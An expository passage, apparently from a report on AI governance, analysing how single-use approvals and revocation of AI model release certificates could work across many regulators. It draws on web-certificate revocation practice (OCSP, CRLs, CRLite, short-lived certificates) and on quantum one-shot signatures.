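The closest AI examples are systems that control messages and payments. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a registry for permissions that let AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) spend money. Each permission contains a nonce that the verifier accepts once, and the registry deletes nonces after a fixed period. This is safe only if each permission expires before the registry deletes its nonce.

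*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes how companies can sign their agents' outputs. A verifier can keep its own list of nonces, but the prototype has no list shared between verifiers. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that its system rejected a valid proof when someone presented it again with a different nonce or for a different order. This check ties a proof to one request but doesn't limit how many proofs the holder can generate.

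### Why disconnected verifiers can't prevent reuse

Suppose a one-time token is valid at m verifiers that cannot contact each other. An honest holder might go to any of them first, so each must accept the token unless it has a record of accepting it before.

Suppose a dishonest holder copies the token and presents it to all m verifiers. Each verifier receives a valid token and has no record of an earlier use, just as it would if an honest holder had come there first. Since it would accept the token from the honest holder, it also accepts the copy, and all m uses succeed. If every verifier keeps its own list of used tokens, a second attempt at any of them will fail, so m is also the maximum.

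Better signatures don't prevent reuse, since the token is genuine, and nonces don't either, because the holder can answer each verifier's nonce separately. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) likewise say that enforcing single use without quantum technology requires some form of global agreement, such as a blockchain or a trusted public noticeboard.

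The argument depends on three conditions: the holder can copy the token, each verifier would accept it the first time it is presented there, and the verifiers can't communicate. Preventing the extra uses requires changing one of these conditions.

Occasional communication between verifiers reduces the risk. If they exchange lists of used tokens every T hours, a token used just after one exchange can work at every other verifier for almost T hours. If the first use comes at a random moment, the remaining time averages T/2. With daily exchanges, a token can be reused for 12 hours on average and 24 at worst, which is plenty of time to send a file to 30 offices.

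### Simultaneous claims and broken connections

A shared online registry can still fail if checking and recording are separate steps. Suppose regulators in Norway and Chile receive the same token:

| Time | Norway | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.00 | Asks whether the token is unused; the registry answers yes | |
| 10:00:00.01 | | Asks the same question; the registry answers yes |
| 10:00:00.02 | Accepts the token and records its use | |
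| 10:00:00.03 | | Accepts the token and records its use |

The registry has to check the token and mark it as used in one atomic operation, meaning one that no other request can interrupt. It answers yes if the token was unused and no otherwise. If two requests present the same token, the registry then refuses the second, however close together they arrive.

If a regulator grants the permission before recording the token's use, a crash between the two steps also lets the holder use the token again. If the regulator records the use first, a crash can make an honest holder lose the token without getting the permission. *ZK-ACE* (2026), a design for authorising blockchain transactions, proves that nobody can reuse a spent authorisation. The proof assumes that the system records the use and carries out the action together, and it excludes crashes that undo only part of a transaction. A registry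 could reduce the harm to honest holders by storing the number of the request that claimed each token. After a crash, the regulator could then repeat the same request and get the same answer.

A registry on a single computer stops working when that computer fails, so the operators may want several copies. With five copies, they could require three to agree before anyone accepts a token. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so an honest registry can't approve two claims to the same token. But if a broken cable separates two copies from the other three, regulators who can reach only those two must either refuse every token, including honest ones, or accept tokens that the other side may also be accepting. This tradeoff is an example of the CAP theorem, and faster computers can't remove it.

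The registry's operator could learn of a release before the laboratory announces it. Regulators could send only digests of long random serial numbers, but the operator would still see when each digest arrives. The registry should also require the holder's signature on each claim, so that nobody else can use up the token.

### Ways round the limit

A verifier-bound token works offline because only the verifier it names will accept it. If the holder later wants to use a different verifier, the issuer can't safely sign a replacement until the first verifier confirms that it has not accepted the original and never will.

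If a permission covers many uses, each verifier can have a quota. Suppose an approval allows 60 installations of a model worldwide, and each of 30 regulators may register two. The total can't exceed 60, even if the regulators never communicate. But a laboratory that wants ten installations in one country will be refused after two, even if the other 29 regulators have 58 unused. A regulator could transfer part of its quota to another in a signed message, provided it reduced its own quota first. Quotas don't help when a permission covers a single use, since only one regulator could have a quota above zero.

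Trusted hardware can make the token difficult to copy. The issuer gives the laboratory a tamper-resistant chip that signs one acceptance, names the verifier in it, and records the use with a monotonic counter. Verifiers don't have to communicate with each other, but they have to trust a device that the laboratory may hold for years. If the laboratory extracts the key, it can sign a genuine-looking acceptance for every verifier. The hidden identities in an electronic coin could be a second safeguard, because the bank could still trace the owner of a broken device.

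Penalties leave the extra uses possible and try to make them unprofitable. If each extra use is worth g to the holder, verifiers detect the cheating with probability d and the penalty is P, cheating at all m verifiers loses money on average when

d × P > (m − 1) × g

With 30 regulators and an extra use worth €10 million, the penalty would have to exceed €290 million if detection were certain, and €580 million if the chance of detection were one half. The laboratory could pay a deposit so that the money was available. Chaum and colleagues also describe coins with hidden information that becomes recognisable once the owner cheats, so that the bank can send shops a blacklist of the owner's other coins. Privacy then depends on computational assumptions and is no longer unconditional.

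This works well for small payments but much less well for permission to train or release a dangerous model. A fine can't undo downloads of the weights, and a state may refuse to pay it.

### Quantum keys that work once

Ordinary signing keys are data, so their owners can copy them. A one-shot signature uses a key stored in a quantum state, which nobody can copy and which signing destroys. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, explain that even a signer who generates the key can't sign a second message with it. In symbols, for any attacker with a quantum computer and a realistic amount of time,

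Pr[two different messages both verify under one public key] ≤ negl(λ)

where λ is the security parameter, as before.

The key is a superposition, a quantum combination of all the points in a hidden set. Each point is a string of bits, and any point that begins with the message is a valid signature on it. To sign, the holder increases the share of points that begin with the message and then measures the state, which leaves one point and destroys the rest. Finding a second point would mean finding two inputs with the same hash.

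The issuer could sign the laboratory's public key together with the words "one use". The laboratory would then use the quantum key to sign a message naming one regulator. It could copy that message, but every other regulator would see the wrong name. The regulators would need only ordinary computers and their own lists, and could all be offline.

Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry introduced one-shot signatures in 2020 but later retracted their security proof because of an error. Shmueli and Zhandry gave the first construction with a proof based on widely studied assumptions, including that indistinguishability obfuscation can hide how a program works even from people who have its code. In *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2025) reduced the key size from the order of λ⁴ qubits (quantum bits) to λ². For λ = 128, ignoring constant factors, the key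 shrinks from about 268 million qubits to about 16,000. The paper still describes the obfuscation as computationally intensive.

In June 2026, Muraleedharan and colleagues at BTQ Technologies and QPerfect published detailed quantum circuits for key generation and signing. They left out the obfuscation because its overhead was too large, but the scheme is not secure without it. The design also needs a trusted party to generate its public settings. Anyone who learned the secret values behind those settings might be able to forge signatures, so rival states would have to agree on who generates the settings.

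Storing the key is another obstacle. In *Practical quantum tokens*, Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues (2026) review devices for a related kind of quantum token and call quantum memory a major unsolved challenge. The record they cite for keeping a quantum state intact is 18 hours, so a laboratory with such a memory couldn't save a permission for use the following week.

Some quantum tokens don't need quantum memory. *Practical quantum tokens without quantum memories and experimental tests* (2021) calculates an upper limit on the chance that a cheater gets a token accepted in more than one place. Kukharchyk and colleagues describe one such scheme, S-money, as relying on a network of trusted agents and on limits to how fast signals can travel. Such a scheme looks more promising for financial trading than for regulators who spend days out of contact.

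### One approval and thirty regulators

Suppose an international body approves a trial release of model A to a million users in one country and lets the laboratory choose which of 30 countries to use. The approval contains a serial number and the laboratory's public key.

With a shared registry, the laboratory signs a request that names Norway and includes a nonce from Norway's regulator. The regulator checks the signatures and claims the serial number in the registry. If the laboratory sends Chile a request at the same moment, only one of the two claims succeeds, and the trial in the other country does not start.

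The 30 countries might not trust a single operator. Each could run a copy of the registry and require 20 copies to approve a claim. Any two groups of 20 share at least ten members, so up to nine dishonest copies couldn't get two rival claims approved. If four copies lost their connection, the other 26 could still approve claims, but if the network split into two groups of 15, neither group could. The countries would also need a rule for resolving rival claims when neither reached 20 approvals.

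Without a registry, the laboratory could start 30 trials with 30 million users. The possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Most trials that can start | What an honest laboratory gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared registry; regulators refuse when cut off | 1 | It may have to wait during an outage |
| Shared registry; four isolated regulators keep accepting | 5 | Nothing |
| Regulators exchange lists once a day | 30 | Nothing |
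| Regulators exchange lists once a day, and trials start only after a full exchange | 1 | It waits up to a day, or longer if a regulator is missing |
| The approval names one country | 1 | It has to choose in advance |
| The laboratory holds a single-use chip | 1, or 30 if it extracts the key | It depends on the chip working |

The one-day waiting period looks practical for a release that takes months to prepare. Each regulator would record the request but withhold permission until all 30 had compared lists. If two had received the same serial number, they could cancel both requests, because the laboratory must have signed each one. But if one regulator failed to report, the other 29 would have to keep waiting, or grant permission and risk that the missing regulator had received the same approval.

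Naming the country in advance is simpler still, and is probably the best choice if the laboratory already knows where it wants to hold the trial. If the international body wants to approve the release in all 30 countries, an ordinary reusable certificate is enough, but every regulator needs a way to find out if the body later withdraws it.

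## Web certificates: withdrawing a certificate that is already in circulation

Website certificates are the largest test so far of whether an issuer can withdraw a certificate from a very large number of verifiers. A website certificate ties a public key to a domain name for a limited period. A certificate authority issues it, the website holds it, and a browser usually verifies it. A thief who copies the website's private key can impersonate the site to anyone who accepts its certificate, so the issuer revokes the certificate, and the revocation has to reach every browser. Mozilla's *CRLite*, which describes how Firefox receives revocations, reports that issuers sign tens of millions of certificates a day and that about four million revocations were in force in 2025.

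### Three ways to check whether a certificate is revoked

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). The issuer signs a list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked, with its issue date and the date the next list is due. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, rules agreed by certificate authorities and browser makers, require an issuer to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Even if nothing has changed, it must publish one at least every four days, or every seven if all its certificates also support live queries.

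Live queries use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) describes it as an alternative to downloading lists of revoked certificates. The browser sends a certificate's serial number to the issuer's server and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

With stapling, the website requests the OCSP answer about its own certificate and sends a copy to each visitor along with the certificate. The website can't alter the signed answer. The visitor's browser doesn't need to contact the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn who visits the site.

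| Method | Who fetches the status | What happens if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | The browser, in advance | It can use its stored list until the next one is due |
| Live query | The browser, during the connection | It must refuse the site or connect without an answer |
| Stapling | The website, in advance | It can send its stored answer until that expires, and then has nothing to send |

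Browsers have generally connected anyway when a live query failed, because otherwise a fault at one issuer would make all its customers' websites unreachable. But a thief who can redirect a visitor to a false site can often block the query too, so the check tends not to stop this kind of attack.

A website could close this gap with a marker in its certificate, called Must-Staple, which requires browsers to refuse the site if no answer comes with the certificate. A thief could then no longer succeed by leaving the answer out. Few websites used the marker. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, reported in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that "a very small percentage" of its customers had asked for it.

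### Replaying a "good" answer

Suppose an issuer signs a "good" answer on Monday that is valid for seven days. On Tuesday a thief steals the website's key, and the issuer revokes the certificate within the hour. The thief can still staple Monday's answer to the revoked certificate, and browsers will accept both until the following Monday. The thief could have even longer, because the agreed rules allow answers to last between eight hours and ten days.

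A nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer to a live query. *RFC 9654* (Sharma), the current standard for OCSP nonces, requires browsers and other clients that implement it to send at least 32 random bytes. The issuer's server then includes the same bytes in its signed answer.

However, the server is allowed to leave the nonce out. Sharma warns that an attacker on the network can exploit this by intercepting the request and returning an earlier answer that has no nonce. The browser can't distinguish this from a fresh answer by a server that doesn't support nonces. If it rejected all answers without nonces, it would reject many fresh ones too. Sharma proposes that servers sign answers that expire sooner, which limits how long an old answer can be replayed but doesn't prevent replay.

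### Why large services left out the nonce

An answer without a nonce is the same for everyone who asks about a certificate, so the issuer can sign it in advance and let other companies' servers store and deliver copies. *RFC 9919*, by Ito, Wilson and colleagues, specifies a version of OCSP for high-volume services. Under an early draft, the IETF's *RFC5019bis* (2023), a server that holds only answers prepared in advance should return the most complete answer it can when it receives a request with a nonce.

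In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025), the head of Let's Encrypt, reports that the organisation's OCSP traffic peaked at about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second. Only 15,000 a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers, because a delivery network answered the rest from stored copies.

With nonces, the issuer would have had to sign all 140,000 answers separately. By comparison, take an issuer with 400 million current certificates that signs a new answer for each one every four days. It needs

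400,000,000 ÷ 345,600 seconds ≈ 1,160 signatures a second

however many people ask. (The 400 million is an assumption for illustration.) Signing in advance also lets the issuer keep its signing key off the servers that face the public.

Nonces work even less well with stapling. The website normally fetches its answer before the visitor connects, so the answer can't contain a nonce chosen by the visitor.

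### The end of live queries

In July 2023 certificate authorities and browser makers voted to make OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) records 28 issuers and all three participating browser makers in favour, and one issuer against. During the discussion, Thayer (2023), in *Discussion Period Begins*, objected that many programs, judging by the traffic, still depended on OCSP even though it was unreliable.

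Let's Encrypt removed OCSP addresses from its new certificates in May 2025 and switched off the service on 6 August. Aas gives privacy as the main reason. Each query revealed to the issuer which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting, and even an issuer that kept no records could be legally compelled to start keeping them. Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025) reports that Google's certificate authority postponed its own shutdown to May 2026 because customers had asked for more time.

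The same ballot created a category of short-lived certificates that issuers don't have to revoke. These could last up to ten days at first, and up to seven if issued from 15 March 2026. The rules already let a revocation list or an OCSP answer remain valid for up to ten days, and a thief could replay a "good" answer for that long. In this respect, a ten-day certificate without revocation was no worse than a longer one with it.

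Ordinary certificates are also getting shorter. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining, and with the support of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. It set this timetable:

| Certificates issued from | Longest validity |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
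| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

According to the ballot, a certificate describes the facts when it is issued and becomes less reliable with time, for example when a domain changes hands. Its other argument is that revocation requires several parties to act, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered everyone certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that because revocation is unreliable, a stolen key for an ordinary Let's Encrypt certificate could remain useful for up to 90 days. The short certificates are optional because customers need automatic renewal to use them comfortably. In July 2026, Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* still described the vast majority of its certificates as lasting 90 days, so most websites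 do not yet use certificates short enough to do without revocation.

### How long an offline verifier can be wrong

An inspector with a laptop in an isolated data centre is in the position of a browser that can't download a new list. Suppose she checks a certificate that the issuer has revoked since her last download. Let

- r be the time of the revocation
- e be the time the certificate expires
- l be the time the issuer signed her stored list
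- A be the greatest age at which she still trusts a list
- c be the most by which her clock may be slow.

At true time t, her clock may show only t − c. The certificate isn't on her list, so she accepts it as long as

t − c < e and t − c < l + A

Both conditions must hold, so the earlier deadline decides. The last moment at which she can accept the certificate is min(e, l + A) + c, and her exposure, the time for which she may accept it after revocation, is

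min(e, l + A) + c − r

Suppose the issuer revokes a certificate at noon on 1 June. The inspector's list dates from noon on 30 May, and her clock may be an hour slow.

| Certificate expires (noon) | She trusts a list for | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Any length of time | 213 days and 1 hour |
| 31 December | 30 days | 28 days and 1 hour |
| 31 December | 7 days | 5 days and 1 hour |
| 4 June | 30 days | 3 days and 1 hour |

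An issuer may also take up to d after a revocation to publish a new list, and she may download an old list that omits the revocation just before the new one appears. Her worst case is therefore min(e − r, A + d) + c. With seven-day lists and a one-day publication delay, that is eight days and an hour for a certificate with a distant expiry date.

The formula also shows how to choose between lists and short validity. In the last row, the list could be a month old without affecting the result. But if a certificate has no expiry date and the inspector accepts lists of any age, her exposure is unlimited.

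Setting the limit A low makes offline work harder, just as short expiry periods do for signed lists of releases. If the limit is seven days, an inspector who spends two weeks without a connection has to refuse every certificate in the second week. If the laboratory can set her clock back by a year, it can add a year to her exposure.

### Fitting millions of revocations into a small file

Browsers could rely less on live queries if they could store every revocation. Mozilla counted about 3,000 active revocation lists totaling 300 MB, far too much for every user to download each day. Google Chrome instead receives a hand-picked selection. In 2025 this contained about 35,000 of the four million revocations, or 1%, in a daily file of 600 kB.

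A Bloom filter can store a list of revoked certificates more compactly, but it occasionally gives false alarms. It is a row of m bits, all 0 at the start. For each of the n revoked certificates, the issuer uses k hash functions to choose k positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To check a certificate, the browser computes its k positions. If any of those bits is 0, the certificate isn't on the list. If all are 1, it probably is, but other certificates might have set those bits by chance.

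After the issuer has entered all n certificates, a given bit is still 0 with probability of about e^(−kn/m), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718…. The chance of a false alarm for a good certificate is therefore about

p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

For a fixed size, p is smallest when half the bits are 1, which happens when k = (m/n) × ln 2. Then p = 2⁻ᵏ, so the number of bits for each entry is

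m/n = log₂(1/p) ÷ ln 2

To get a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the issuer would use about 28.8 bits per entry and 20 hash functions, since log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.93. One million entries would take 28.8 million bits, or 3.6 MB, compared with 32 MB for a plain list of 32-byte digests.

With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, about 100 out of 100 million good certificates would be wrongly rejected. Each of them would fail every time, in every browser with that copy of the filter. The website's owner would have done nothing wrong, but would lose all visitors using those browsers and have to get a new certificate or wait for a new filter.

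Mozilla's CRLite avoids mistaking good certificates for revoked ones, provided it knows about them. Public logs record website certificates when issuers sign them, so Mozilla can test the good ones before it publishes anything. A first filter narrows the candidates, and a second separates the revoked certificates from the false alarms. Because the second filter corrects the first one's mistakes, the first can be much less precise and therefore smaller.

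Firefox users download an average of 300 kB of revocation data a day, made up of a snapshot of about 4 MB every 45 days and small updates in between. The snapshot uses roughly 8 bits per revocation, less than a third of what the Bloom filter uses. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours, and Mozilla says it includes all revocations. Mozilla measured these figures itself, but the code is public and a public dashboard shows the current sizes.

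Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to stop live OCSP queries for the most common type of certificate in Firefox 142. These queries typically delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds. As CRLite's share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

Regulators of AI models may never need this kind of compression, because a plain list of digests for 10,000 withdrawn releases would take up only 320 kB and produce no false alarms. Compression would become useful if issuers certified every chip or every small training job. However, CRLite's correction step requires the list's publisher to have a full set of the valid certificates, which laboratories may want to keep private.

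### Withdrawing the approval of a model

Suppose a regulator approves model A in March 2026. In October, the regulator revokes the release certificate because repeated safety tests show that the model fails a test it was thought to have passed. Hosting companies that check the regulator's list each morning will stop offering the model within a day or so. Anyone who already has the weights can keep running them, because they work without the certificate.

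A browser protects its user by refusing to connect to a site whose certificate has been revoked. Revoking a release certificate has a similar effect only if the user needs something that a verifier controls, such as rented servers or a decryption key. For weights that anyone could download, revocation is little more than a warning to people who check for it. A website's operator can replace a revoked certificate within minutes by generating a new key, whereas the laboratory has to fix the model and have it tested again.

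The regulator could also do without a list and stop a model by not renewing permission to operate it, which is the method behind chip licences. If each permission lasted 160 hours, even an offline host with a correct clock would reject the model within a week of a failed test.

An outage at the regulator could then take approved models offline, although hosts that renewed each permission halfway through its term could withstand an outage of up to 80 hours. A regulator could also remove a model without giving a reason by letting its permission lapse, so the rules should treat a refusal to renew as a decision that the laboratory can appeal.

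Short-lived certificates make no sense for a statement that run A used 8 × 10^24 operations in March 2026. Websites use them because the certified facts can change, but the facts about a past run won't. If a run certificate expired every week, someone would have to keep re-signing it for decades, and it would become useless if the issuer closed. A run certificate should have no expiry date, with a public list of corrections in case the issuer finds a mistake.

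The regulator's list of withdrawn approvals would have to keep its entries permanently, because a historian checking an old approval in 2031 would need to know whether and when it had been withdrawn. The rules for websites let issuers remove an entry once the certificate has expired, which is fine for browsers because they reject expired certificates anyway.

### Signatures made before the revocation

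A revocation can also apply to the issuer's key rather than to a model. Suppose a thief copies the regulator's signing key on 1 June, and the regulator discovers the theft on 20 June, having signed 40 genuine certificates with that key since January. Rejecting everything signed with the key would make all 40 worthless, but if verifiers accept everything dated before June, the thief can backdate a forged certificate to March.

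A trusted timestamp solves this. When the regulator signs a certificate, it sends a digest of the signature σ to an independent timestamp authority, which returns

Sign(authority's private key, H(σ) ‖ time)

The timestamp proves that the signature existed by the stated time, so verifiers can accept a certificate if it was timestamped before the key was stolen. An entry in a public signing log can prove the same thing if verifiers trust the log's clock. Website certificates rarely need either, because the browser only has to check whether the site's key is good at the moment of connection.

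The cut-off must be the date of the theft, not the date of its discovery. If verifiers accepted every timestamp up to 20 June, they would accept forgeries made in the 19 days after the theft, because the timestamp authority would have given them valid timestamps too. With a cut-off of 1 June, verifiers would reject those forgeries but also any honest certificates from the same days, which the regulator would have to check and sign again. A timestamp that the laboratory obtains in July for a certificate from March is too late to show that the certificate existed before the theft.

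If an approval is revoked because the model failed a safety test, the old signature is still good evidence that the approval was genuine, whereas a stolen signing key casts doubt on it. A court deciding whether a hospital had permission to use model A in May therefore needs the reason for the revocation, as well as its date, the original approval and the approval's timestamp. Website revocations are a poor model for recording that reason. Mozilla found that about half give none and that issuers use the available reason codes ambiguously.

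### Who may revoke, and wrongful revocation

Under the agreed rules for website certificates, the holder, the issuer or an organisation that checks applications for the issuer can start a revocation. Anyone else can report a problem. The issuer must investigate within 24 hours and send its preliminary findings to the holder and the person who reported the problem. In choosing when to revoke, the issuer should consider how serious the problem is, how revocation would affect the website and its users, how many reports it has received, and who made them. For example, a police officer's report of a crime carries more weight than a customer's complaint that an order never arrived.

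Letting the holder revoke a certificate makes sense for websites, because a site's owner is usually the first to learn that its key was stolen. It would be risky for run certificates, because a laboratory that had declared a very large run could revoke the certificate and tell a second regulator that no valid evidence of the run existed. The laboratory should be able to report an error, but only the issuer should be able to withdraw the certificate, and the original should stay visible.

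For release certificates, wrongful revocation is the greater danger. A rival could submit a false test result, or a government could press the regulator to remove a foreign model. Hospitals that depended on the model might then lose it overnight. The issuer of a website certificate can't reverse a revocation, because the rules forbid temporary suspension and require the revocation entry to stay until the certificate expires. A mistaken revocation does limited harm when a replacement is free and takes minutes, but a new safety approval might take months.

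A regulator could therefore let one official suspend an approval for, say, 14 days, after which the approval would come back into force unless a second, independent body had confirmed the revocation. Each list entry would have to include the end date so that an offline inspector could apply it without another download. This is an untested sketch, and 14 days is a long time for a hospital to be without a tool it relies on.

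When verifiers work offline, both wrongful acceptances and wrongful refusals last longer. If the regulator cancels a wrongful revocation, an inspector who downloaded the list the night before will continue to refuse the model until she gets a newer list. If she trusts lists for 30 days, the laboratory may wait almost a month for her to accept its certificate.

An issuer may also have to revoke all its certificates at once, for instance if its signing key is stolen. Since December 2025, certificate authorities have had to state that they have a plan for mass revocation and that they test and improve it. An AI regulator would need such a plan too, including a way to reissue sound approvals before the services that depend on them go offline.
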